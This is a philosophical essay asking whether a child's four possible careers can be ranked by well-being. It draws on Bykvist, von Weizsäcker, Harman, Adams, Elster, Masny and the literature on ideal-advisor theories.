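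The rule gives each life one score, whichever life the child goes on to lead, but it still needs a common scale. Bykvist replies that we compare the strength of people's attitudes all the time, as when we say one man loves his wife more than another man loves his. He also suggests measuring how strongly someone favours a life by how strongly they prefer it to something they feel neutral about. This gives every judge the same zero, but doesn't settle how big a point is. We don't need points to compare a self who would like their life with one who would hate theirs. We could probably also tell an engineer who barely likes the job from a composer who adores hers. But in the table all four adults love their lives, and composing wins by 95 to 90. I doubt that everyday comparisons of feelings are that precise.

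### Objections to the diagonal rule

Voorhoeve's example of Paul shows what the diagonal rule might require of someone. With his artist's values, Paul rates life as a struggling artist 0.8 and life as a successful banker with a banker's values only 0.3. If he became that banker, he would rate his new life 1. By the rule, the change makes him better off, though he doesn't want it and would see it as losing what he cares about most. Voorhoeve objects that this neglects our important interest in having the values we want.

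Bykvist counts only desires that are rational, autonomous and authentic, which would exclude Paul's desires if the bank had brainwashed him. But Voorhoeve assumes that nobody coerced or manipulated Paul, who might have changed by making new friends. The objection seems stronger as a point about what Paul should do than about how well off he would be. Loyalty to a person or a cause sometimes leads people to turn down things that would benefit them, and Paul could refuse to become a banker for a similar reason.

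The alternatives also have problems. If we always judge Paul by his values as an artist, then once he is a banker we will call him badly off by standards he no longer accepts. Voorhoeve also considers averaging a person's values, weighted by how long they held each. On that view, if Paul spent thirty years as an artist and ten as a banker, evening classes in art appreciation would count as good for him as a banker, even if he saw no point in them.

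Another objection concerns change within one life. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, applies the diagonal rule to periods of a life, so that how good your youth was for you depends on how you felt about it when you were young. Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, imagines a young person who dislikes the fact that they will own a certain ring in old age. Since they will actually own it, something they care about goes against them, and Moreno sees no reason to ignore this when judging how well off they are in youth.

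This is a good objection about periods of one life, but it hardly applies to the four careers. The mathematician may hate the idea of composing but never has to compose, so the wish not to compose is never frustrated. Moreno accepts that the diagonal rule is very intuitive when attitudes concern only what *would* happen.

The rule is also limited to attitudes. Bykvist offers it for lives that are equally worthwhile in other respects. Anyone who thinks great theorems or great music make a life better, whatever the person feels about them, needs more than the numbers on the diagonal to compare lives.

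### Getting there by small improvements

In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker (2005) calls it "not really feasible" to compare two situations by judging each with the preferences adapted to it. He asks instead whether someone could get from one situation to the other by steps they would welcome at the time.

Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, defines an improvement sequence as a series of baskets of goods in which a person used to each basket prefers the next one. For example, someone used to mild food might refuse a very hot curry but enjoy a slightly spicier dish than usual. Once used to that, they might want a little more spice, and eventually they might love the curry. If they could get from mild food to hot food in this way but not back again, it would make some sense to call the hot food better,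 even without comparing how much they enjoyed their food before and after their tastes changed.

The idea fails if the steps can lead back to the start. In the marriage case, a person prefers to marry while single and prefers to be single while married, so each change looks like an improvement, but two changes return them to where they began. Von Weizsäcker calls such preferences anti-adaptive. He calls preferences *adaptive* if a person who prefers y to x while used to x still prefers y to x once used to y.

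Adaptive preferences alone don't prevent cycles. His counterexample has the same pattern as the three lives that Bykvist uses against Dominance. A person in A prefers B, in B prefers C, and in C prefers A. They are still glad of each move after making it, but three moves bring them back to A.

Von Weizsäcker proves that, under some assumptions, adaptive preferences never produce a circular improvement sequence. Preferences must be continuous, so that tiny changes in the goods or in a person's tastes don't reverse a preference. More of everything must always be better. He also restricts how the preferences that come from different habits can differ.

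He gives a much shorter proof for the case in which we *can* compare utility across different tastes. Let U(y; x) be the utility of basket y to someone used to x, and suppose that people get the most from a basket when they are used to it. If someone used to x prefers y, then

U(x; x) < U(y; x) ≤ U(y; y).

The first part holds because they prefer y, and the second because getting used to y can only make them like it more. Each step therefore raises the utility of the basket they have, as judged by someone used to it. Because this utility keeps rising, the person can't return to the basket they started with. This utility is the score on the diagonal, so this proof assumes the common scale that the longer proof doesn't need.

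He also proves a converse. Suppose improvement sequences never form cycles, and what people end up buying at given prices and income doesn't depend on their initial tastes. Then there is a single ranking V, unaffected by changes in taste, such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when an improvement sequence leads from x to y. This seems to be the kind of ranking the child needs.

In *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, Vanberg questions whether V shows what is better. Von Weizsäcker assumes that people would choose an improvement sequence over staying put, even knowing that their tastes will change. Vanberg finds this plausible for learning to enjoy the piano, but less so for alcohol and tobacco. And even if someone would welcome every step, it doesn't follow that the end is better for them than the beginning. A policymaker who thought the end was better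 might force people straight to it, as a parent might force a child to play the piano. Vanberg thinks such force would conflict with von Weizsäcker's own concern for individual freedom.

### When one path rules out the others

In the four-career table, no improvement sequence can begin. The mathematician prefers mathematics to the other three lives, and each of the other adults likewise prefers their own. The preferences count as adaptive and there are no cycles, but only because nobody wants to move, so we learn nothing about which life is better.

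Smaller steps might help. A mathematician could take an evening class in harmony, write a few songs, and cut back on research as the music got more interesting. But von Weizsäcker's proof depends on goods that come in any quantity, and he notes that it doesn't carry over to goods that come only in whole units. Some career changes can be made gradually, but a job such as an engineer's is hard to take up in small parts.

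Even a smooth route from mathematics to music wouldn't let us compare the child's options. Someone who starts composing at forty-five has led a different life from someone who has composed since childhood. The route might show that a mathematician would do well to switch, but the child is choosing between whole lives, and nobody can live one whole life and then move on to another.

The assumption that starting tastes don't affect where people end up is also doubtful here, since the example is about paths that lead to different tastes. Without that assumption, von Weizsäcker explains, a person may settle at one point even though the same budget allows another that V ranks higher. They may have no reason to leave, because every small change they can afford looks worse. An improvement sequence to the better point may exist, but the person would need to borrow to afford its early steps.

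His example is how Britain, Germany and Switzerland pay for health care. People in each country strongly prefer their own system, and he thinks none of the three could realistically adopt another's. He guesses that the systems differ in V, so that two of the countries could improve by changing, but doesn't say which two.

The child could reach any of the four careers by steps that each seemed like an improvement at the time. The future composer enjoys her piano lessons and then wants harder pieces, while the future engineer moves from toy bridges to real ones. By von Weizsäcker's test, each adult life might be better than staying as the child was at eight, but the test wouldn't show which of the four is best.

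## Why preferring your own life does not show it was best

Suppose one of the four lives would have been best for the child, say the composer's. If the mathematician, the philosopher and the engineer each believe that their own life was best, all three are wrong. They may still be reasonable to prefer the lives they led, in the sense of wanting, all things considered, things to have gone as they did. Someone can be glad to have married their husband without believing that no better match existed.

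### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide by imagining how they will feel about a choice later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could work on a paper or go to a movie. She realised that if she worked, she would be glad of it the next day, so she concluded that she should work. This looks like good reasoning, and people also use it for bigger decisions, such as whether to take a job that pays less but leaves more time for family.

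The same reasoning fails in other cases. A fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a baby now. She knows she would love the child and would never wish she had waited, so it seems to follow that she should go ahead. In another case, parents must decide whether their deaf baby should get a cochlear implant, which would let him hear and speak. If they refuse, he will very likely grow into a happy adult whose friendships and character owe a lot to his deafness, and they won't wish he had turned out completely different. Harman thinks the girl should wait and the parents should choose the implant. She admits that her view of deafness is controversial, but her objection to the reasoning requires only the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer leaving him deaf.

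We could dismiss the later gladness if it came from a drug that made terrible choices feel wonderful. But a woman who had a baby at fourteen may understand her situation perfectly well. She can grant that things would have gone better if she had waited and still prefer the life in which she has her son. Harman thinks her preference is reasonable.

Harman traces the faulty inference to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse at judging facts or values, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible. If you know that tomorrow, with better evidence, you will expect rain at the weekend, you may as well expect it today. Beliefs are always supposed to be true, and the truth about the weekend doesn't change overnight. But what it is reasonable to prefer can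 change without new information, because you can come to love someone. Before the girl conceives, she has no son to love, so she doesn't yet have the reason that would later make her gladness reasonable.

The child with four possible careers is in much the same position. She could reason that she should become an engineer because she will be glad if she does, but the same argument applies to the other three careers, so the conclusions conflict. Harman also denies that all four choices must be reasonable because she would be glad of any of them. The girl deciding whether to conceive at fourteen would be glad of either choice, and Harman holds that conceiving would still be a mistake.

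The child also cannot simply pick the career she would be *most* glad to have chosen. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave the whole family considerably worse off, but Mary would love that child and find the thought of life without them unbearable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that as a mother of five she would rate her life 60 and life without the fifth child 10. As a mother of four, she would rate her life 80 and life with a fifth child 65. She would be much gladder to have had the fifth child (60 − 10 = 50) than to have stopped at four (80 − 65 = 15), but she would like her life less. Bykvist's diagonal rule avoids this problem because it compares only the 60 and the 80, not the gaps.

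Gladness about a choice is a useful sign that it was better when you are glad because it was better. Harman would be glad she worked on the paper instead of going to the movie because working on it really was better. She says this connection can break when the gladness is unreasonable, rests on misleading evidence, or comes from attachment to someone or an inability to identify with the person you would otherwise have been. A woman who has been a composer for thirty years could easily have trouble imagining herself as an engineer. Her gladness would then be weak evidence about which career was better, even if there is nothing wrong with it.

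The child could ask older people for advice, but they may make the same mistake. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, discusses the objection that parents' testimony about parenthood is unreliable because they base it on how glad they are that their own children exist. Composers who recommend composing may likewise be judging by how glad they are to have written their own music.

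### A life too different to wish for

Harman's main cases involve love for another person. Thirty years earlier, Adams (1979) made a similar point about people's attachment to their own lives in *Existence, Self-Interest, and the Problem of Evil*. He was asking why a good God might allow suffering, and one of his examples was Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing to a fever at 19 months. She later learned several languages, graduated from college and seems to have lived a happy life.

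Adams supposes, for the sake of argument, that Helen Keller would have been even happier if she had kept her sight and hearing. He still thinks it would not have been reasonable for her, as an adult, to wish for that other life for her own sake. Hardly a day of it would have resembled any day she lived after the fever, and it would have contained very little of what she cared about. Wishing for it would have been much like wishing that somebody happier had lived instead of her.

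Adams says such a life has no "self-interest relation" to the actual one. The relation is weaker the earlier the two lives diverge, at least up to some point in adulthood, and it tends to fade with time. Ten years after a disaster, you may still think the life you had planned would have been better, but no longer want it, because it would not have included your present friends and work.

A fifty-year-old composer may have little reason to want the life she would have had as an engineer, which branched off from hers in childhood. At eight she had no such reason to prefer composing, because all four possible lives would have continued the one she had led so far, and she had not yet formed the attachments that would later tie her to one of them. Her reason for preferring her actual life developed as she lived it, so it could not have helped her choose.

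In some of the best-known cases, unlike the four careers, a different person would come to exist. If the fourteen-year-old waits to have a child, she will have a different one, and the son she would have had now will never live. Adams notes that his own parents would probably never have met without the First World War. Wishing such things undone means wishing somebody out of existence. The child in Kaarel's example exists on all four paths, which makes her more like Keller or the deaf baby. In real life, though, careers affect who else exists. If the composer has a daughter with a cellist she met at the conservatoire, she has a very strong reason to be glad she went there, but that reason is her daughter rather than the music.

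A childless composer may also have good reason to prefer her life. Setiya (2016) argues in *Retrospection* that it can be rational to respond more strongly to the particular facts that give you reasons than to the fact that such reasons exist. The composer knows her quartets bar by bar, but she knows only that life as an engineer would have contained something to be proud of. On Setiya's principle, she can reasonably care more about the quartets even if she accepts that the bridges would have been at least as good.

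### Gauguin looks back

In his 1976 essay *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti without knowing whether he is good enough. Lang (2018), in *Gauguin's lucky escape*, examines how success is supposed to justify him. If Gauguin becomes a great painter, his life will draw much of its meaning from that success, and he will look back on his decision from a standpoint he didn't have in Paris. He will have a basis for thinking he was right to go, though his family can still complain. If he turns out to have no talent, he will have no such basis.

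R. Jay Wallace accepts that the successful Gauguin can't regret leaving, but denies that this justifies his decision. *Précis of The View from Here* (Wallace 2016) summarises the argument of his 2013 book. All-in regret about something means preferring, on balance, that it had gone otherwise, and affirmation means preferring that it had not, so nobody can take both attitudes to the same thing at once. Wallace thinks that people who affirm what they are attached to also commit themselves to affirming whatever was necessary for it, which he calls the affirmation dynamic. Gauguin affirms his life as a painter, so he also affirms the departure that made it possible, even though the decision to leave was wrong when he made it.

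If the ancestors of someone you love met while fleeing a famine, your love may commit you to affirming the famine. Wallace accepts this uncomfortable consequence and calls it a modest form of nihilism, because the famine doesn't deserve to be affirmed. If he is right, affirming something is different from judging it good.

But Wallace may not be right about the dynamic. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews was surprised by how little he says in its defence, and the case for it is weaker for careers than for children. Wallace (2016), *Replies to Symposiasts on The View from Here*, responds to an objection from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. A mother who affirms her child has to affirm the decision to conceive, much as anyone who intends an end has to intend the means. Kolodny sees no such link between Gauguin affirming his life and affirming the painting that makes it seem worth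 affirming to him. Wallace agrees that the pressure to affirm both is less clear in Gauguin's case, and describes it as a need for one's attitudes to be coherent.

A composer can therefore love her work without being sure she was right to take it up. Even if she affirms the choice, she can be sorry that she had to make it, as Wallace's Gauguin can wish he could have painted in Tahiti without abandoning his family.

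### Preferring a life and judging it better

Harman's young mother and Adams's Keller can both accept that another life would have been better and still prefer their own. The adults in Kaarel's example go further, and each thinks that the other paths "would have been much worse". Attachment to their own lives can make their preferences reasonable, but it doesn't support the judgment that the other paths would have been worse.

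The four adults can each prefer their own life without conflict, just as four parents can each love their own child most. But if the adults are all answering the same question, at most one of them can be right that their own life was best. If each is 90 per cent sure, their confidence adds up to 360 per cent, but the chances of each life being the single best can't add up to more than 100 per cent.

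They might all still be reasonable, because they have different evidence. But suppose the composer learns that she would have been just as sure about engineering if she had become an engineer. She should then become less confident, unless she can point to something she has learned about how the two careers compare.

Perhaps the adults are speaking loosely. People say "it would have been a disaster" when they mean they are very glad it didn't happen. This reading makes the four adults more reasonable, but they would then be expressing attachment, and their remarks would be even weaker evidence about the worth of the other lives.

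Adams draws the same distinction for whole societies. He would "quite strongly prefer" that humanity survive than that a more excellent species replace it, and he doesn't think worse of himself for this. He also thinks a good person could want Welsh culture to continue while knowing that something better might grow in its place. He doesn't defend these preferences by claiming that the replacement would be worse.

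### Sour grapes

The adults' low opinion of the other lives could instead come from rationalisation. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster was criticising the practice of measuring welfare by whether people get what they want. By that measure, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he no longer wants them.

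Elster finds such a preference suspect because of how it arises. The fox's limited options change what he wants without his noticing. Elster contrasts this with character planning, which is deliberately shaping your own desires, as a Stoic might try to want only what is within reach. Someone planning their character tries to value what they can have, rather than belittling what they can't, as someone with sour grapes tends to do. Elster also separates adaptation from learning by asking whether the change would reverse. If you move to the city and come to prefer it, but would prefer the country again as soon as you moved back, you have probably just got used to wherever you live. If you had learned what was good about the city, you would probably still see it after you left.

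The composer's love of music passes these tests. At eight she could have taken any of the four paths, so she didn't come to love music because the others were closed. Her low opinion of engineering is more suspicious. It looks like sour grapes if she formed it the year she failed an engineering entrance exam, but not if she already held it when she was free to become an engineer. We could also offer the fifty-year-old engineer five paid years at a conservatoire and see whether he still has contempt for music. If his contempt vanishes within a week, that would suggest it was sour grapes too. If he turns the place down, we learn less, since he may just not want to leave his colleagues.

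Growth of character also changes what people want, but it needn't make them want less. A composer who has grown may hear faults in work that satisfied her at twenty and set herself harder problems. A resigned composer may stop hoping to write anything good and tell herself that it never mattered. The two are often hard to tell apart from outside. Lang imagines a Gauguin whose art comes to very little, and who regrets leaving until he decides that the journey was worthwhile anyway. He may have discovered something about the value of trying, or he may have lowered his standards because he couldn't meet them.

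Even a real change of character doesn't prove improvement. Harman considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. She doesn't mind what other people would call her laziness, and she likes her tendency to challenge authority. In the army she would become tougher and more respectful of authority, and would come to value those traits. Her later approval wouldn't be sour grapes, because no option has been closed to her, but she denies that it is a good reason to enlist. The fox's reason for calling the grapes sour was also bad, though they may have been sour anyway.

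People can also be too quick to call a preference adaptive. Harman notes that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes criticises the view that deaf people's preference for their own lives is sour grapes. Harman doesn't think the preference is misguided either, but she denies that it shows deafness is as good as hearing. Likewise, we can deny that the composer's gladness shows composing is best without accusing her of deceiving herself.

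### Does an unlived life make the actual one worse?

Someone who had four talents and used one may feel that she has lost something, even if she prefers the life she has. *Wasted Potential* (Masny 2022) argues that a life can be worse because of what could have happened in it but didn't. Its main example is Sophie Germain, an early nineteenth-century French mathematician. Her parents tried to discourage her interest in mathematics, the École Polytechnique barred her because she was a woman, and other scholars regularly ignored her work. She still had close relationships, many pleasures and important achievements.

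Masny finds Sophie Germain's life both heartening and tragic, however long he thinks about it. He thinks this is because her well-being was high but she realised much less of her potential than she could have. On his Dual Theory, both affect how good a life is for the person who lives it. He imagines that Germain's sister Angélique had the same well-being but no extraordinary talent for mathematics. He thinks Sophie's life was worse overall, because it fell further short of what it could have been.

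He defines a particular person's potential as the highest well-being they could have had without a significant change to their constitution, whether or not they knew about it or could easily have reached it. The prejudice against Germain kept her from realising her potential but didn't reduce it.

Masny prefers to subtract something from the value of a life for unrealised potential. A simple way to write this is

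G = W − k(P − W),

where G is how good the life is overall, W is well-being, P is potential and k is how much each point of shortfall counts. Suppose the four adults' ratings of their own lives (90, 80, 85 and 95) measure their well-being, the child could not have done better than 95, and k is 0.5.

| Life | Well-being | Shortfall | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematician's | 90 | 5 | 87.5 |
| Philosopher's | 80 | 15 | 72.5 |
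| Engineer's | 85 | 10 | 80 |
| Composer's | 95 | 0 | 95 |

The order always stays the same. The formula can be rewritten as G = (1 + k)W − kP, and P is the same whichever life the child leads, so a life with more well-being always comes out better overall. Counting wasted potential widens the gaps between the four lives but gives the child no new reason to choose one over another.

The composer also loses nothing for her three unused talents, because P is the well-being of the best single life she could have had. That seems right, since nobody can have four whole careers. A review in Commonweal makes a similar point about Setiya, who at twenty could have studied medicine, poetry or philosophy but not all three, and who always knew he would get only one life.

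One of Masny's examples suggests a harsher view. Eve is good enough to try for the Olympic marathon but enters a minor local race instead and narrowly wins. Masny thinks her failure to realise her athletic potential "in that part of her life" overshadows the win. But if each talent had its own potential to fulfil, a child with four talents would be bound to waste most of them, and each new gift could make her prospects worse. It is more plausible to measure her potential only by the best life she could have had.

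Even then, an extra talent can count against her. Suppose another child's only gift is for mathematics, and her life could never have been worth more than 90. If she leads the same mathematician's life as the child with four talents, hers is worth 90 overall and the other child's only 87.5. Masny accepts that it would be better to be born without a gift you will never use. He cites the basketball player Michael Jordan, who won six championships and finds it maddening that he might have won a seventh. Masny thinks Jordan would be glad to learn that a seventh had never been possible. Perhaps he would, but he might just be relieved to stop regretting it, and that relief wouldn't mean his career had been any better.

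Masny considers the rival view that Germain's life could have gone better but that this doesn't make it any worse. He replies with the case of Billy, who rarely leaves the house or talks to anyone but is becoming attached to his brother. When we learn that Billy has a severe cognitive impairment, and that this bond is probably as good as it could be, his life no longer seems quite as bad for him. Someone who holds the rival view could say that it seems less bad only because we have stopped comparing Billy with other boys. Masny doesn't claim to have proved his theory, and he acknowledges that not everyone shares his intuitions.

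Under the subtraction formula, a modest life can also count as not worth living even if it contains more good than bad. If the child ended up with a well-being of 30, her life would score 30 − 32.5, or −2.5. Masny is willing to accept results like this, at least for a human whose life is no richer than a mouse's. For readers who aren't, he suggests W²/P, which gives about 9.5 and still ranks the four careers in the same order.

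If the Dual Theory is right, the mathematician can consistently say that her life was very good, that she wouldn't swap it, and that she wasted some of her potential. To know how much she wasted, she would have to know how well the other three lives would have gone.

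## Whether someone who knew every life could rank them

None of the four adults knows how the other three lives would have gone, so it seems natural to look for a judge who does. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill proposed that to find out which of two pleasures is more valuable, we should ask people who know both. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, puts the idea more broadly: if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, that option does more for her well-being.

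The test works well for food. Someone who doesn't want to eat pineapple may still love it after one bite, and she can then try melon and compare the two with the same palate. But nobody has been both a lifelong composer and a lifelong mathematician. Someone who switches from mathematics to music in middle age hasn't lived either life in full, and her comparison may be biased, because people who leave mathematics have probably enjoyed it less than those who stay.

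### What an informed self would want for you

Later philosophers replaced Mill's experienced judges with an imaginary one. On a full-information account, what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you knew all the relevant facts. The point of adding the facts is to correct mistakes. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong post co-written by crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to drink from a glass because they think it holds water, when it holds bleach. (CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal about what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer.)

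The informed self can't determine what is good for you simply by reporting its own wants, though. If you want to see a film, it is good for you to look up when it starts, but your informed self already knows the time and so has no wish to look it up.

Railton deals with this in two steps. He takes a person, A, and imagines A+, who is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination. A+ also has complete knowledge of A's body, mind, abilities, history and circumstances, and of the laws of nature that apply to them. We then ask A+ what he would want A to want, or to seek, if he were in A's actual position:

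X is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to want X.

The blog post *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents the second step as Railton's way of avoiding a known error, defining a person's good by what they would want under conditions that would change what they need. The child's informed self would not need piano lessons, since she already knows everything they teach, but she might want the ordinary child to take them.

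The advice appeals partly because it comes from the child herself and not from a stranger. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the underlying intuition that we shouldn't judge a person's life by ends completely alien to her own. So the judge has to know all four lives thoroughly and still be recognisably this child. The critics argue, in different ways, that she can't do both.

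### Which informed self?

Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, criticised an earlier version of the theory by the philosopher Richard Brandt. Nobody can know everything, so we would have to alter a person's mind to make room for the knowledge, and there may be many ways to do that. Suppose we could prepare the child by giving her either an enormous memory for sound or enormous patience with abstraction. Each version of her might learn every fact about the four careers, and one might then recommend composing and the other mathematics. The definition gives us no way to choose between them. We could add a rule about how to alter her, but as Campbell (2006) points out in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, the rule might be arbitrary, or we might pick it for the answer it gives.

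Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls the whole approach "unworkable". One of his objections is that a person's outlook changes as she ages, so her informed selves at eight, twenty and fifty may give conflicting advice. The child's case is worse because she has four possible selves at fifty. Even if we teach the composer everything the mathematician knows, she will still weigh it with a composer's priorities.

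Full information would surely settle some of their disagreements, but crazy88 and a co-author note that the claim that informed judges would generally agree is substantial and needs its own defence. If the composer and the mathematician are both fully informed and still disagree about whether quartets matter more than theorems, we have another table of conflicting ratings, from better-informed judges.

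### Living all four lives

The informed self could learn about the lives by report or by experience. A report might describe every hour of the composer's life and everything she felt. Sobel argues that for some lives such a report isn't enough, because only someone who lives them can know what they are like. Philosophers often illustrate this with Mary, a scientist who knows all the physics of colour but has never seen any. She seems to learn something when she first sees red.

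*Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the debate by the writer Gwern, quotes a 2006 thesis by Anton Tupa, who doubts that knowing what something is like is "evaluative in any important sense". On Tupa's view, a judge with enough facts about a life could assess it without adopting the point of view of the person living it. A doctor who has never had a migraine can tell that migraines are bad for people. Music is a harder case, because the composer claims to have learned how good the music is by listening to it.

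A judge who must live the lives could do so in sequence, remembering the earlier ones. Campbell points out that if every life included 1963, the news of President Kennedy's assassination would shock her only the first time. Memory would also change how she experienced the four careers. If she composes after a lifetime of mathematics, she may listen to a fugue as if it were a proof, and a failed premiere will hardly hurt if she remembers a triumphant career and expects two more. Don Loeb added in 1995 that repetition itself can leave a judge bored, bitter or indifferent, and this judge would have to go through the same early childhood four times.

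Changing the order of the lives doesn't help. Four lives can come in 24 orders, and in each she lives only the first life as the child would have lived it. If we kept just the first life from each order, we would be back to the four adults we started with, who each knew one life.

So Sobel considers a version with amnesia, in which the judge forgets the other lives while she lives each one and gets all her memories back at the end. Now the failed premiere hurts as much as it should. But when the memories return, she remembers both loving proofs and finding them tedious, and she has to decide what to make of this with whatever values she has at that moment. Sobel objects that the judge may misjudge a life she lived with a very different outlook, because suddenly recalling it may be quite unlike having lived it.

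It is also unclear what her values should be. If she goes back to being eight, a child's tastes will decide between four adult lives. If she keeps the values of the last life she led, her ranking again depends on the order in which she led them. A mixture of all four sets of values would need weights, and we wanted her to tell us how much weight to give the composer and the mathematician.

Sobel also suspects that the procedure could drive the judge mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but perhaps anyone enough like the child to speak for her would go mad. His last worry is that a judge used to such perfect understanding might see any ordinary life as we would see our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the child would be better off dead. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a comment on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, answers that the judge could evaluate what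 each life would be like for the person living it, instead of measuring it as a loss from her own position. This worry also applies about equally to all four careers, so it may not affect their order.

### A judge with no tastes of her own

In 1995, Connie Rosati doubted that such a judge makes sense. In a review for BEARS, Kurt Norlin explains her argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Choosing one of these lives, unlike choosing peach ice cream over licorice, means developing some sensibilities and stifling others. To appreciate either life fully, you have to be a certain sort of person. A judge who could fully appreciate both would have to be such a chameleon that she would have no personality left to make her prefer one.

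For the careers, this means the judge must feel the mathematician's excitement about a proof, which includes thinking it well worth missing a concert for. She must also feel the composer's opposite conviction as strongly as the composer does. If she keeps a settled character of her own, she can choose between the lives, but she will only partly appreciate at least one of them.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that trying to imagine the judge leads to hard problems, but not that the judge is impossible. People manage something similar on a small scale. A woman who has lost her faith may remember vividly what prayer meant to her and still have a view about whether she was right to give it up. But she judges as the person she became, and a woman who had gained faith might remember unbelief just as vividly and reach the opposite verdict.

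Rosati also asks why the child should care what this judge wants. If you hate chocolate, an imaginary version of you being obsessed with it doesn't give you a reason to order chocolate pie. She argues that the theory identifies a person with her current motives, so it can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu replies that people's motives include ideals about who to become, so a child who wants to be wiser already has a reason to listen to a wiser self. That seems right, but an eight-year-old's ideals are probably too vague to help with her choice, since she can hope to grow up wise and brave in any of the four careers.

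Gwern complains that critics like Sobel and Loeb treat the ideal judge too much like a human being. A powerful enough mind needn't suffer from boredom or madness as we do. This answers Loeb's point about boredom. But each human limitation we remove makes the judge less like the child, and that likeness was the reason for taking the judge's advice.

### Comparing lives two at a time

Campbell thinks a judge of this sort can succeed if we ask her an easier question, which is how satisfying each life feels from the inside, moment by moment. His judge lives the lives with amnesia, then compares them in pairs and may relive any of them. A life gets two points for each win and one for each tie, where a tie means she can't confidently tell which felt better.

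Suppose that the levels of satisfaction are those in the table, and that she can detect only differences of more than five points.

| Life | Satisfaction | Wins | Ties | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer's | 95 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Mathematician's | 90 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Engineer's | 85 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Philosopher's | 80 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

She can't rank the composer's life against the mathematician's, or the mathematician's against the engineer's, but she can rank the composer's against the engineer's. The full order can be recovered from these comparisons using the points. If her only weakness is that she misses small differences, adding a fifth life might break a tie but could never put a less satisfying life above a more satisfying one. Averaging the adults' opinions didn't rule out such a reversal.

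Campbell expects different judges to agree, because how good an experience felt is a fact about the experience, whoever is judging it. He grants that nobody can fully appreciate a sadist's life and a philanthropist's at the same moment, but people compare chocolate and strawberry even though nobody can fully taste both at once. This is a fair reply for felt satisfaction, since the judge only has to remember how each life felt, not decide whose pleasures were worth having.

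The method compares lives only by how satisfying they are. Campbell accepts that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, and that their informed self might not want it for them. The mathematician could learn that composing would have felt better and reply that she wanted to prove theorems, not to feel as good as possible. Campbell also assumes that there is a fact about how satisfying each life is. If there isn't, he says, the problem of too many voices returns, and he knows of no adequate solution.

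The task is also easier if we stop asking for a complete ranking. In the discussion under *Against utilitarianism*, a commenter called torekp compares well-being with baldness. A good definition of "bald" doesn't settle whether some people are bald, and a good theory of well-being may likewise leave some pairs of lives unranked. We could say that one life is better for the child than another only if every well-informed version of her would recommend it. That would rank a happy composer's life above one in which she drinks herself to death at thirty, but it wouldn't rank the four successful careers she asked about if her informed selves disagreed about them.

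### Advisers who know less

Norlin suggests that much of the trouble comes from the word "full". If the adviser needed to know only what the person herself could know, she wouldn't need a chameleon's mind, and he thinks Rosati might accept this account. But Rosati later wrote that there are pretty conclusive reasons to reject any theory that bases welfare on desire, so she probably wouldn't. The modest version is still useful, because a child who has talked to some engineers, tried the piano for a year and found out whether she has a tin ear will avoid many bad choices.

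Its weakness is that what she can know depends on where she is in her life. At eight she can't follow advanced mathematics or hear most of what is in a late Beethoven quartet, so she would be choosing by the tastes she happens to have. At fifty she could understand one far better than the other, and which one would depend on the path she had taken.

Crazy88 and a co-author discuss spreading the knowledge over many advisers, an idea they took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In an imagined parliament, some of the versions of a person who have developed along different paths combine their views by voting and making deals. None of them has to live more than one life, so Sobel's worries about amnesia don't arise, but no member can compare their own life with all the others. The result also depends on how the members are chosen. Crazy88 and the co-author warn that if most of the possible lives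 led to madness, a random selection could produce "a vote by the mad".

If each career had one member and each member voted for their own career, the first vote would be a four-way tie. Second choices or deals could break it, but a parliament with five musicians and one mathematician might well decide differently from one with five mathematicians and one musician, and someone has to allocate the seats. The paper offers the parliament as a way to find out roughly what is good for the person, and doesn't claim that the result would define it.

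Yudkowsky questions whether a judge needs to have lived a life to assess it. If he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin a great idea, but he doesn't want anyone to count that as a reason to give him some. He would rather judge his possible futures by his present values, including however much he now cares about his future selves getting what they want. He admits that this moves Sobel's problem more than it solves it. In the child's case, it returns the decision to the eight-year-old. A love of music isn't much like an addiction, but the heroin example shows that having lived her life isn't enough to make the composer right about it.

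### If no judge decides what is good

The philosopher David Enoch has asked why anyone who bases a person's good on her desires should want to improve those desires first. It makes sense to change a watch's battery because the watch is supposed to track the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if wanting something makes it good for you, there seems to be no error for better information to correct.

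Sobel (2009) replies that information shows people what an option would be like. To find your favourite ice cream, a careful tester would cleanse your palate between flavours and vary the order, so that a trace of toothpaste didn't spoil the first one. The tester would do this so that you knew what you were choosing between, and needn't think there is a correct favourite for you to discover. This is a good answer for ice cream, but Sobel's own earlier objections show why it is hard to extend to careers, where experiencing one option changes how you experience the next.

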